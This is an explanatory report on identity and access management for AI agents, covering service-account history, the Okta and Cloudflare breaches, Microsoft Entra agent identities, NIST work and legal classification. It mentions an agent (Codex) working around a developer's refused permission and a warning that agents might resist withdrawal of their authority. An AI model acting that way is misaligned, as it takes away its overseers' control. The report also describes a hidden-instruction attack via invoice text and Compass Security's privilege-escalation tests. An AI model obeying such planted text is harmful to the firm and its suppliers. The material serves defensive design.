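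Other banks have been less willing to treat agents as staff. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan Chase's chief analytics officer, told Bousquette that "digital employees" was mainly a helpful way for business people to think about AI tools. He said agents differ from both human employees and traditional software, so they may need their own kind of access management. He added that the bank would have to decide case by case how much access to give them.

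## What happened when ordinary programs were given their own accounts?

Organisations have given programs their own accounts since the 1960s. A separate account lets administrators limit what a program can reach, but many checks on a person's account depend on things a program lacks, such as a manager or a last day at work. As a result, some programs had wide access and little oversight. In 2023, intruders used such accounts to get into systems at Okta, which sells login services, and Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for websites.

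### Background programs on Multics and Unix

A time-sharing system lets many people use one computer at once, so it must track whose work is whose. On Multics, which MIT developed with Bell Labs and General Electric, the name attached to a user's running programs had three parts: the person, the project and a short code that distinguished simultaneous logins. The system used that name to decide which files the programs could open. Programs that worked for the system as a whole, such as one that copied new files to tape, belonged to nobody, so the person part of their names was blank, according to *Overview of System Control* (Saltzer, 1967).

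Saltzer preferred to use several names across these programs rather than one for all of them, because the system could then restrict each group to the files it needed. The programs were "typically highly privileged", and a fault in one could damage the whole system. A companion section of the manual, Saltzer's *List of System Processes* (1967), names six groups, including ones for backup, printing and accounting.

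Someone was in charge even when the name had a blank in it. Each program that handled operating tasks had a record of the operator whose commands it would accept. An operator could hand over control of the system only by naming a successor who was authorised and already logged in, and the system kept a permanent record of the change.

Programmers were probably calling background programs "daemons" by 1962 or 1963, according to a recollection on Multicians, a website about Multics. A later bulletin, *Secure Daemon Input*, gives one daemon's name as "Initializer.SysDaemon.z", with the program's name where a person's would go. An operator in administrator mode effectively had full control of the system, but certain commands typed in that mode carried the daemon's name, so a check based on that name alone could not have distinguished one operator from another.

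Unix, developed at Bell Labs, let people run a program with its owner's access. Dennis Ritchie patented the method, an extra setting on the program's file, in *Protection of data file contents* (1979). With this setting on, the system temporarily treated anyone running the program as its owner. A game could use this to update a high-score table that players couldn't edit themselves.

Some Unix programs also had their own login accounts. UUCP, which copied files between computers, had an account with a password but no ordinary command prompt. It could read only its own files and those open to everyone. Other programs got far more access than they needed because Unix did not divide administrative powers finely enough. A web server, for example, had to start as "root", the administrator's account, to use the standard port for web traffic, and root could also erase every file on the machine.

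### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the rule of least privilege for "every program and every user". The rule grew out of practice. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the paper expanded a 1974 article in which Saltzer listed five principles drawn from Multics.

Their main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. A program that only needs to read invoices and prepare payments cannot corrupt suppliers' bank details if it has no permission to change them. The rule also reduces the number of programs that can interfere with each other and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

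Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why mistakes about access tend to be on the side of allowing too much. When a mechanism wrongly refuses access, something stops working and people notice quickly, but when it wrongly allows access, everything works as usual and the mistake may go unnoticed. They were writing about flaws in the design of protection systems, but the same is true of permission settings, so an engineer who gives a program too much access may never find out.

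Their glossary defines a principal, the entity that receives permissions, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system", and a user as the individual accountable for a set of activities. For a person's account, the principal and the user are the same. A program can also be a principal, which creates a further difficulty because an organisation then has to name a person to answer for it.

### Hardy's confused deputy

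Least privilege does not prevent every misuse of a program's access. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. It involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run.

1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare wanted it to record statistics in a file there, so it gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.
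2. The same directory contained the company's billing records, which customers had no right to change.
3. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file in which to put debugging information. One customer gave it the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system agreed, because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.
5. The debugging information overwrote the billing records.

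Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had both the customer's authority and its own, and no way to indicate which one it was using. It should have used the customer's authority for the debugging information and its own for the statistics.

A narrower permission would have solved only part of the problem. If the compiler could have written only to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe. But as Hardy pointed out, a customer could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it.

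Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and permit its use. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging information. A customer with no right to change the billing records would have no ticket to supply for them.

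### Windows and the cloud

Companies that ran Windows servers had to choose an account for each service, a program that runs in the background even when no one is signed in. They could use a built-in account with almost complete control of the machine, or create an ordinary user account and enter its password in the service's settings. If someone later changed the password without updating every service that used it, the services they missed would fail the next time they tried to log in.

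Microsoft's managed service accounts, introduced with Windows Server 2008 R2, removed much of this work because Windows creates and changes the passwords itself. Windows Server 2012 extended them to services that run on several machines. That year, Amazon began letting programs on its cloud servers use temporary credentials, which expire and renew automatically.

These changes mostly helped with the part of the problem that software can handle alone, such as changing a password every month, which doesn't depend on what the program is for. Software can't determine from the password who should be responsible for the program or whether it still needs to read payroll data.

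### Why the controls lapsed

Five common controls on people's accounts fit programs badly.

| Control | Why it lapses for a program |
|---|---|
| A manager | The program has no reporting line, and the engineer who set it up may change jobs |
| A leaving date | It never resigns, so the personnel department sends no notice |
| A second login factor | Nobody is there to read a code or touch a security key |
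| Password changes | Other programs may hold copies of the old password |
| Access reviews | The reviewer may not know what the program still needs |

The second login factor lapses because of what a program physically is. The manager and the leaving date lapse because organisations attach those controls to a personnel file, which programs do not have. A firm could record an owner and an expiry date for a program, as it does for a temporary worker. The category therefore does seem to affect these two controls, because it determines which records and procedures apply.

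Access reviews are harder to restore because reviewers fear breaking something. Hardy gives an early example from Tymshare, which broke legitimate programs whenever it tightened its rules on which files programs could open. The rules eventually needed at least 14 logical conditions joined by "and" or "or". Saltzer and Schroeder likewise warned that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt whoever is using it.

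An engineer might leave an unnecessary permission in place to avoid being blamed for a failure. Suppose a payroll program probably no longer uses a permission, but there is a 5% chance that removing it will cause a failure costing $20,000. The expected cost of removal is $1,000. Leaving the permission in place adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a $500,000 breach, an expected cost of $500 a year, so removal pays for itself after two years. But colleagues will blame the engineer for a failure the same afternoon, whereas a breach may happen years later and nobody may connect it with the decision. Switching the permission off for a trial period, with someone ready to restore it, would make a failure less expensive and the engineer's choice easier.

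### The Okta breach

Between September 28 and October 17, 2023, an intruder used a service account to get into Okta's customer support system, according to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). The account could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, thought the intruder had most likely compromised the employee's Google account or personal device.

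The intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files contained session tokens, which prove to a website that someone has already logged in, and the intruder used them to take over sessions at five customers. Okta later found that the intruder had also downloaded a report of names and email addresses, so the breach affected more than 134 customers.

A second login factor might have made the saved password useless, but Bradbury does not say whether the account had one. The clearer failure was in oversight. Okta began investigating on September 29, after a customer reported suspicious activity, but missed the downloads in its own logs for 14 days. Its investigators had checked who viewed support cases, but the intruder had gone straight to the system's list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry. Okta found the account on October 16, using an IP address that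 another customer had supplied.

The same gap in the logs could have hidden an intruder using an employee's account. But a service account should be easier to watch, because a program that does the same job every day leaves a regular pattern. Bradbury reports that investigators had not previously seen the kind of log entry that revealed the intruder. An alert for any new kind of activity by that account might have caught the intruder much earlier.

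### The Cloudflare breach

Cloudflare was one of the five Okta customers, and it was breached again a month later through its own service accounts. The intruder had stolen thousands of Cloudflare's credentials through Okta. The company meant to replace them all but missed one access token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. TechTarget reported that it was unclear why staff believed this, and Cloudflare had not answered its request for further comment by the time of publication.

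Twenty-seven days after the theft, on November 14, the intruder started trying the credentials. The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which included its internal wiki and its bug database, Jira. One of the service accounts belonged to Smartsheet, a work management application, and had administrative access to Jira. Another gave access to the system that stored Cloudflare's source code, and the last gave access to a cloud environment with no customer data.

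The Smartsheet account's administrative access made the breach considerably worse. The intruder used it to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. It also let the intruder install software for controlling the server remotely. Prince and colleagues do not explain why Smartsheet needed administrative access. With narrower permissions, the stolen account would still have exposed some information but been much less useful for these two steps.

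Two controls failed before that. Cloudflare had no reliable record of which accounts were in use, and it did not replace the stolen credentials. Staff who mistakenly thought an account was unused should have deleted it, which would have been just as effective as giving it a new password.

Other controls worked. The intruder tried to get into many other systems and failed. Prince and colleagues credit access limits, firewalls and the physical security keys that employees use to log in. On November 23, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators, and an automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later. The team shut down the account 35 minutes after the alert. By then, the intruder had opened 202 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug reports, and had copied 76 collections of source code to the server.

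Cloudflare had been much quicker to notice misuse of people's accounts. In October, the intruder took over two employees' accounts, and Cloudflare detected this more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. Cloudflare took nine days to notice that someone was using the service credentials. The intruder may have been more careful the second time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Both companies wrote these reports themselves and had reputations to protect, although CrowdStrike, a security firm, independently examined the Cloudflare breach and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. The reports show how a neglected service account can do harm, but they cannot show how many service accounts have more access than they need. Figures from companies that sell tools for finding such accounts are a poor substitute for an independent count.

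### NASA's "digital employee"

Office bots revived the idea that a program might be a kind of employee. In May 2017, a NASA office began using a bot called Washington to copy information from emails into personnel files. It had its own computer, email account, permissions and role, and a NASA manager said the office was "really thinking of it as a digital employee", according to GCN's *NASA's newest employee isn't human* (2017). Washington followed fixed rules, so the description did not depend on the bot making its own decisions.

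Such bots need the same kind of access as a person because they work through the same screens. The CIO Council's *Robotic Process Automation in Federal Agencies*, a paper by US government technology leaders, describes them as programs that imitate a user's actions in existing software. It distinguishes attended bots, which work alongside a person, from unattended ones, which run alone. It also warns that bots are so easy to create that agencies could lose control of them.

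At first, many agencies had employees watch their bots as they ran. Federal News Network reported that the bots ran eight hours a day under this supervision, and that running them around the clock would require agreement with the agencies' security staff. The supervision limited what the bots could do, and agencies needed better rules about accounts before they could relax it.

### Federal guidance on digital workers

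In *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (2019), Russell Vought, then acting head of the White House budget office, told agencies to manage the identities of bots and AI as well as people. Agencies had to keep these identities "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed" and be able to revoke a bot's credentials.

US government agencies found it difficult to give bots their own accounts because their procedures were designed for human workers. The *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), from GSA, the agency that provides shared services to the US government, reports that some forms had fields for details such as a bot's workstation location. The usual forms also had no field for the name of the person who looked after the bot. Some teams could not get individual user accounts for their bots, so they ran them on service or group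 accounts, which made the bots harder to tell apart from other software. *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce?* (Medved and Myers, 2021) introduced the playbook as help with these problems.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a category can affect controls through procedure. The choice of account affected how easily the agency could track what a bot did, even though the bot and its task were the same. That choice often depended on what the team was allowed to request, not on whether anyone thought of the bot as a worker.

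The playbook assigns two named people to most bots. A sponsor, who must be a government employee, is responsible for the bot's compliance. A custodian runs the bot from day to day, changes its passwords and monitors its inputs and outputs. The custodian should have about as much access as the bot, which makes it harder for people to use a bot to reach data they aren't allowed to see. Both people must confirm their responsibility every year, or every six months for the most dangerous bots. The agency should remove a bot's access when it no longer needs the bot.

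The number of these controls that apply depends on a six-part score. The table shows this score for two versions of an invoice agent at a government agency. One drafts payments while a clerk watches, and the other pays suppliers overnight without review.

| Part of the score | Drafts with a clerk | Pays alone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without supervision | 0 | 10 |
| Reads internal data, but no personal data | 5 | 5 |
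| Uses internal and external networks | 10 | 10 |
| Affects outside organisations | 25 | 25 |
| Has a standard account | 10 | 10 |
| Acts on its own conclusions | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 (moderate) | 70 (high) |

Both versions need a sponsor and a custodian who confirm their roles every year. Under the playbook's April 2025 update, the version that makes payments on its own also needs a phishing-resistant login method and daily instead of weekly performance reports. So the guidance bases oversight partly on what a bot can do without a person.

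But access affects the score far more than autonomy, which accounts for at most 20 of 250 possible points. If the invoices contained personal data, the data line would rise from 5 to 55. The totals would then be 100 and 120, both above the threshold of 91 for "critical", the highest level, so the difference in autonomy would no longer change the level.

That weighting suits fixed programs, because their access limits the harm they can do and their behaviour is fairly predictable. It suits agents less well because the score is a sum, so acting without review adds ten points whether the software updates a public map or treats hospital patients. If risk is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, acting without review should add more points where the harm is greater.

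Bots that score 35 or less may not need their own identity, and therefore may not need a sponsor. One of the playbook's examples, an unattended bot that gathers public COVID-19 data for a map, scores exactly 35. The playbook is also only advice that agencies can adapt, so it is evidence of what the government thought agencies should do, not what they did.

### Do the lessons apply to AI agents?

Lessons about stolen credentials apply to agents with little change, because an intruder with a password can use the account whether it normally belongs to a backup program or an agent. A firm therefore needs a list of its agents' accounts, a named person for each one, a way to replace every credential after a theft, and a date on which access ends unless someone renews it. Cloudflare's experience also supports automatic alerts when an account gains new permissions.

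Least privilege still limits damage, but an agent's needs are harder to work out. An engineer can watch a fixed payment program for a year, including the year-end accounts, and then remove the permissions it never used. An agent might do the same job in a different way next month, or get a different job. Its past actions are a weaker guide to its needs, so the firm has to decide in advance which actions the job should include.

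The confused deputy problem is worse for agents. A customer could direct Hardy's compiler only through the name of a file, but an agent that reads invoices might follow an instruction hidden anywhere in the text. For example, a dishonest supplier could add a line asking for other suppliers' price lists. The supplier has no right to see them, but an agent with the finance team's access could open them and attach them to its reply.

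Running the agent under the clerk's own account would not solve this if the clerk can open the price lists too. Hardy noted that people hand their authority to any program they run, which makes Trojan horses possible. His tickets offer better protection, because an agent that held tickets only for one invoice and the matching purchase order could not open the price lists or send them. But a compiler's programmer can decide in advance which ticket goes with which step, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. A person, or software that the invoice cannot influence, would have to choose the agent's tickets before it started reading.

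Checks on a program's code are also less informative for agents. The playbook recommends code reviews and presents its validation steps as a way to confirm that a bot "will only act as programmed". Reviewing the code around an agent can show which tools it can use, but not which it will choose. Its behaviour may also change when a supplier updates the underlying model, even if the firm has not changed its own code. Monitoring has a similar weakness. An agent's normal activity varies more than a backup program's, so an alert for anything unusual would either go off too often or miss real trouble.

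Agents may also respond differently from fixed programs when a firm removes access. A fixed program that loses a permission it needs will usually fail. Engineers fear this, but they can at least learn from the failure what the program was using. An agent may find another way to finish the job, as Codex did when a developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused its requests. The firm would avoid an outage, but it would need to check what the agent did instead before concluding that the permission had been unnecessary.

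## What do today's identity systems do with an agent once it is classified?

An identity system keeps a record of every person and program that can log in, and each record has a type. The type determines which rules apply when an agent requests access, whatever the administrator believes about agents. In Microsoft Entra, registering the same invoice agent under a different type changes which login checks apply to it and whether someone must be responsible for it.

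### How the type selects the rules

Before an agent can use a service such as a shared document library, Entra must give it an access token, a temporary pass for that one service. Microsoft describes how Entra decides:

1. The agent requests a token.
2. Entra identifies the token's subject, meaning the identity that the token will represent. This can be a person, an agent or an agent's user account.
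3. Entra finds the rules that administrators have written for that subject and that service.
4. If the request satisfies the rules, Entra issues the token, and the service then decides what to allow. Otherwise the agent gets no token.

These rules, which Microsoft calls Conditional Access policies, protect only services that use Entra for logins. An agent that connects with an API key, a fixed string of characters that works like a password, bypasses them.

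### A separate type for agents

Microsoft advises firms not to register agents as ordinary applications or human users. Its alternative, the agent identity, is Microsoft's existing application record with special rules attached. For an invoice agent, the setup would go like this:

1. A developer creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. The blueprint holds the credentials, such as a certificate, and can list permissions that its agents may inherit.
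2. The developer uses the blueprint to create an agent identity for each agent, perhaps one for the London office and one for New York. An agent identity has no password or key of its own. When an agent needs a token, the blueprint's credentials are what prove to Entra that the request is genuine.
3. If suppliers email their invoices to the agent, an administrator also creates a user account for it, because a mailbox needs one. Each of these accounts belongs to a single agent identity.

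With a blueprint, an administrator can disable every invoice agent at once, or write a rule that also covers invoice agents created later. Microsoft expects some firms to create and destroy agents thousands of times a day, too often for anyone to configure each one individually.

### Owners, sponsors and "hiring managers"

Entra divides responsibility for an agent among three roles, which Microsoft defines by what each can do.

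| Role | Required? | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | No | Changes settings and credentials, disables or deletes the agent | Only for agents or blueprints they own |
| Sponsor | Yes | Decides whether the firm still needs the agent, requests access for it, disables it | Cannot change its settings or credentials |
| Manager | No | Requests access for the agent's user account | Cannot change or delete the agent |

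Microsoft describes the manager of an agent's user account as its "hiring manager or operational owner". This manager can request more access for the agent but cannot shut it down. A firm that assumed the role worked as it does for human staff might discover this in an emergency, when the manager had to find an owner, sponsor or administrator to shut the agent down.

A firm can easily meet the sponsor requirement without anyone thinking about it. If a signed-in user creates an agent and names no sponsor, Entra usually makes that user the sponsor. The same happens in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little code. A developer may therefore be the one who decides whether the firm still needs an agent they built. An agent identity can also have up to 100 sponsors, including whole groups, and when that many share the duty, each may leave it to someone else.

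### Acting for a clerk or acting alone

When an agent uses delegated access, the token represents the person and records the agent as the one acting, so Microsoft Entra applies the rules for that person. When an agent uses its own identity, Entra applies the rules for agents instead. Microsoft describes the agent's access in this case as "broad, tenant-wide", meaning it can extend across the whole organisation.

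Some agents use both a user's access and their own. The invoice agent might answer a clerk's questions during the day using the clerk's access, and match every office's new invoices at night using its own. If the firm requires clerks to confirm their logins with a second factor, that rule protects the daytime work but not the nightly run. A reviewer who looked only at the clerk's permissions would also miss most of what the agent can open.

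### The invoice agent under three registrations

The table shows what happens to some common controls under each registration if the agent runs only at night, with nobody signed in. It draws mainly on Microsoft's planning guide.

| Control | Ordinary application | Ordinary human user | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required sponsor | Missing | Missing | Applies |
| Second login factor | Does not apply | Fails, because nobody can respond | Does not apply |
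| Log entries that identify an AI agent | Missing | Missing, and the agent looks like a member of staff | Apply |
| Special limits on powerful permissions | Missing | Missing | Apply to some permissions |
| Procedures for staff who join, move or leave | Do not apply | Apply, but may cut off the agent by mistake | Do not apply, so the sponsor decides whether it stays |
| One switch for all agents of a kind | Missing | Missing | Applies, through the blueprint |

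The human account is arguably the worst of the three, because its controls appear to work. When the agent fails a login rule, it stops, and an administrator under pressure to get invoices processed may exempt the account from the rule. The account would then look like an employee's but lack the protection that employees' accounts have.

The advantages of an agent identity are its logs, its sponsor and the limits on its permissions, not stricter login checks than a person gets. In an early list of supported features, Microsoft wrote that rules about second factors, devices and locations did not apply to agent identities. Administrators could either block an agent, including one that Entra rated as risky, or let it through.

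None of the three registrations requires anyone to check whether the agent matched the invoices correctly. The type affects access and helps oversight by making actions easier to trace, but reviewing the work is up to the finance team and its accounting software.

### An "AI teammate" in the finance group

In Entra, Microsoft uses the terms "digital worker" and "AI teammate" for agents that have their own user accounts, with a mailbox and access to chat. An administrator can put these accounts in the same security groups as human staff.

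This gives the agent a colleague's access but not all of a colleague's controls. If the finance group can open the supplier files, adding the agent to the group lets it open them too. But Conditional Access cannot select agents' user accounts by group, so a login rule for the finance group does not apply to the agent. A rule for "all users" doesn't apply to it either. A rule for agent identities doesn't cover the account, because Entra treats the agent's identity and its user account as different types. The firm has to write a separate rule for the account.

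An administrator who thinks of the agent as another employee could easily assume, wrongly, that "All users" includes it. The software applies controls based on the agent's type of record, and in this case those controls differ from the ones the administrator would expect.

An application's name does not affect which controls it gets. Microsoft warns developers that if they register an ordinary application, "labeling it an 'agent identity' doesn't make it one." An ordinary application named "Accounts Payable Colleague" would still not be required to have a sponsor.

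Tags are different because access rules can refer to them. Administrators can give agents custom tags, such as "finance" or "approved for payments", and write rules that apply to every agent with a given tag. Changing an agent's tag then changes its access, even if nobody in the finance team knows the tag exists.

### Independent tests of the design

Compass Security, a security firm, tested Entra's agent identities in mid-2026 and confirmed that the type of record matters in practice. Its tester could not add credentials directly to an agent identity, a restriction that Microsoft's description implies. Two roles that administer ordinary applications could not control agents. In about 460 tests of who could change what, only 60 attempts succeeded.

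The limits on permissions were weaker. The tester tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions, and Entra blocked 97, or about 9%. Many permissions are harmless, so that percentage means little by itself. It is more worrying that Entra allowed several permissions that Compass considers among the most dangerous, including one that enabled much the same attack as a blocked permission. The tester also found no restrictions on the roles an agent identity could hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

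Blueprints create a risk of their own, because anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials can log in as any of its agents. In one demonstration, a tester started with the account of a blueprint's owner and gained full control of the organisation's Entra system. This worked because one of the blueprint's agents held a dangerous permission, which an administrator would have had to grant.

Microsoft recommends separate blueprints for agents that don't share a security boundary. Suppose a firm has 40 agents and each blueprint's credentials have a chance p of leaking. With one blueprint, the expected number of exposed agents is 40p. With four blueprints of ten agents each, it is still 40p (4 × 10 × p). Splitting the agents up makes it much less likely that all 40 will be exposed at once, but it reduces the average number exposed only if some credentials are safer than others. The main benefit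 is probably that a payments agent no longer shares credentials with an experimental one.

Compass also found two problems with oversight. Permissions an agent inherits from its blueprint did not appear on the agent's own record, so a sponsor who checked only that record could approve far more access than they realised. And in a simulated attack on another organisation, the tester met Entra's requirement for a sponsor by entering the username of someone who worked there. That person need not have known about the malicious agent.

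The tester found that sponsors' only technical control over agents was the ability to add more sponsors. This seems to contradict Microsoft, which lets sponsors disable an agent, but disabling was not among the actions Compass listed. The testing took about two weeks and did not cover Conditional Access, and Microsoft may since have changed some of what the tester found.

### Okta's approach

Okta, which competes with Microsoft in login services, puts more emphasis on the connection between an agent and the software it uses. Its *Survey* of companies that buy business software urges software makers to adopt a protocol called Cross App Access. Today, a customer might connect an agent to its sales database with an API key that gives it access to everything. Under the protocol, the customer's identity system would control which records the agent could reach and which tasks it could perform.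 Administrators could cut off an agent's access everywhere from one place, and event-level logs would replace anonymous service accounts.

The protocol Okta recommends would close a gap in Entra, whose rules have no effect when an agent uses an API key and never asks for a token. But it depends on each software maker adopting it. A firm can quickly change an agent's type in Entra itself, but it can't make its accounting supplier accept a new kind of connection. Okta also has a commercial interest in recommending the protocol to software makers, because it sells the identity systems that would manage these connections.

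### NIST's work on agent identity

No official standard specifies which type of record firms should use. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 5, 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session about the feedback.

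NIST later argued, in an August post, that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. That supports keeping a separate record for each agent, though not Microsoft's version specifically. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which matter for agents because a stolen token can work for whoever holds it. NIST published a second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October.

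The project is still at an early stage. In November, NIST was still asking on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether a demonstration would be the best way to help. The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people would write "AI". NIST now plans to release material and take comments continuously. The trade publication Forkast (2026) reported that nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by midyear.

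For now, the types available for classifying an agent depend on the vendor. A firm that moves an agent to another provider may find that the new system has no equivalent of a sponsor, even though the agent and the firm's opinion of it are the same.

Types also can't help with agents that never register. NIST points out that when consumers give an agent their own passwords, a business may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The business's system would then apply its rules for people, because it recorded the login as a person's.

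### Which type do firms choose?

Published surveys do not show how many agents have the type of record Microsoft recommends. The account types in Baron's survey do not match Entra's. The survey's "dedicated identity" could be an ordinary application record that only one agent uses, and its "application identity" could be an Entra agent identity, which is technically an application record. The survey also covered firms that use other vendors' systems.

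Surveys show that older methods remain common. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 44% of organisations used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Strata, an identity software company involved in the survey, presents these figures as current use, which overstates current use. Strata gives 35% for shared service accounts, compared with 43% in Baron's survey. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of security chiefs, 21% of organisations used shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions to govern agents' access. The questions differed, and all three surveys involved companies that sell identity products, so the range is more informative than any one number.

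Organisations seem to find it easier to write a policy that distinguishes agents from people than to tell their actions apart. Of Baron's respondents, 64% agreed that their policies explicitly distinguish agents from human users, but only 32% said they could very clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Strata reports that 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

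Sometimes no administrator chooses an agent's type. Copilot Studio gives every new agent an agent identity automatically, and when Microsoft announced a preview of the system, agents from Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry began appearing in customers' directories without any action by administrators. As more firms use these tools, more agents will have the recommended type, but this will be little evidence of what anyone thinks an agent is. Microsoft also requires a paid licence for its agent identity features, which gives firms with small budgets some reason to keep using ordinary application records instead.

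It is also unclear whether agents with the recommended type have less access in practice. In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often get more access than they need, but the published findings do not compare agents by type. Even if agent identities turned out to have narrower permissions, the type might not be the cause, because careful administrators may be more likely both to use agent identities and to keep permissions narrow. A firm could learn more by moving a random half of its existing agents from application records to agent identities, then comparing the two halves' permissions after six months, before moving the rest. Both halves would need the same permissions review at the start, because otherwise the clean-up that comes with a move could look like an effect of the new type.

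## What would change if an agent were treated as a contractor?

A firm that treated an AI agent as a contractor would give it access for one job, with a stated scope and an end date. The firm might also watch the work less closely, because clients usually judge contractors by what they deliver. But the agent could not legally be a contractor, since software cannot be a party to a contract or pay for damage.

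### The right to control the work

Courts in the United States and other common-law countries separate employees from independent contractors mainly by who has the right to control how the worker does the job. A payables clerk is an employee if the firm can set the clerk's hours, methods and order of work. A bookkeeping business that uses its own staff and software to process a month's invoices for a fixed fee is a contractor. The firm can reject a bad result but does not direct each step.

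The right to control matters even if the employer rarely uses it. Courts also consider who supplies the tools, how long the relationship lasts and whether the worker earns a wage or a fee for the job. A firm cannot turn a clerk into a contractor just by calling the clerk one in the agreement.

Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor affects who pays for harm. An employer is usually liable when an employee negligently injures someone in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A client is usually not liable for a contractor's negligence, so the injured person has to claim against the contractor. Exceptions include cases where the client carelessly chose an incompetent contractor or the work is inherently dangerous.

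The control test gives no clear answer for an AI agent. A firm can rewrite the agent's instructions at any time and stop it halfway through a task, which is more control than it has over any employee. But it cannot control how the underlying model reaches a decision, and the supplier may change the model without asking.

If a court called the agent a contractor, anyone it harmed might have a claim only against the software, which owns nothing. The firm would also have less reason to check the agent's work. Some managers in the organisation chart experiment shifted blame onto an "AI employee", and such a ruling would give that shift legal force. The company that supplies the agent is a more realistic contractor, because it can sign an agreement, buy insurance and pay damages.

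### Principals and agents

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of US agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. An employee who orders stock for a firm is its agent. So is an outside lawyer who negotiates for the firm, although the lawyer is usually a contractor. A builder who repairs the firm's roof is a contractor but not usually an agent, because the builder does not deal with anyone on the firm's behalf.

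*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law and the economics of delegation to AI. In one example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and a few months to turn it into $1 million through online retail. The user does not specify which platform to use, which customers to target or how to market the products. A human agent would have to interpret the principal's wishes reasonably, and sometimes ask.

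Human agents have other duties that would be useful in software. They must tell the principal about important facts, and they may not use the principal's confidential information for their own purposes. They can usually appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal.

However, software does not fit the legal definition of an agent. Under the Restatement, an agent must be an individual, an organisation, a government or another entity that can hold rights and obligations. An AI agent can currently hold neither, so it cannot owe anyone a duty.

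Kolt also argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents work poorly on AI agents. A commission motivates a salesperson, but an AI agent does not by default seek money. Programming it to do so could create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Many of its failures also come from a lack of competence rather than motivation, so a bonus would not stop an agent from misreading invoices in foreign currencies.

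Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can work too fast for people to follow. Other AI systems could monitor them, but may have the same faults. A principal can still withdraw an agent's authority, although Kolt warns that this could be expensive if a business depends on the agent, and that some agents might resist. Fines and damage to reputation are unlikely to deter an AI agent.

These problems are worse when an agent is treated as a contractor rather than an employee. A client can leave a contractor alone partly because a contractor who does bad work may lose the fee, lose future customers or be sued. An AI agent faces none of these risks, so one good reason for light supervision is gone. Its supplier has money and a reputation to lose, but a company that sells the same agent to thousands of customers may barely notice when it makes wrong payments for one of them.

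### How courts have classified AI systems

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline came close to arguing that its chatbot was an independent contractor, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A customer had relied on the chatbot's advice that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow.

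British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument. It treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on that site. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, so no higher court tested the reasoning, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's applicant-screening platform, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023, he sued Workday, the company behind the software, rather than the employers. He argued that Workday was the employers' "agent" under US laws against discrimination by race, age and disability.

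In July 2024, a federal court in California let Mobley proceed with his claims about the discriminatory effects of Workday's software, but not with his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley alleged that the software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. If so, employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, which could make the company liable as their agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the court's warning against an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers".

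The "agent" in that ruling is Workday, not its software. Workday is also a contractor in the everyday sense, an outside supplier that does a job for its customers. Its independence did not exempt it from laws written mainly for employers.

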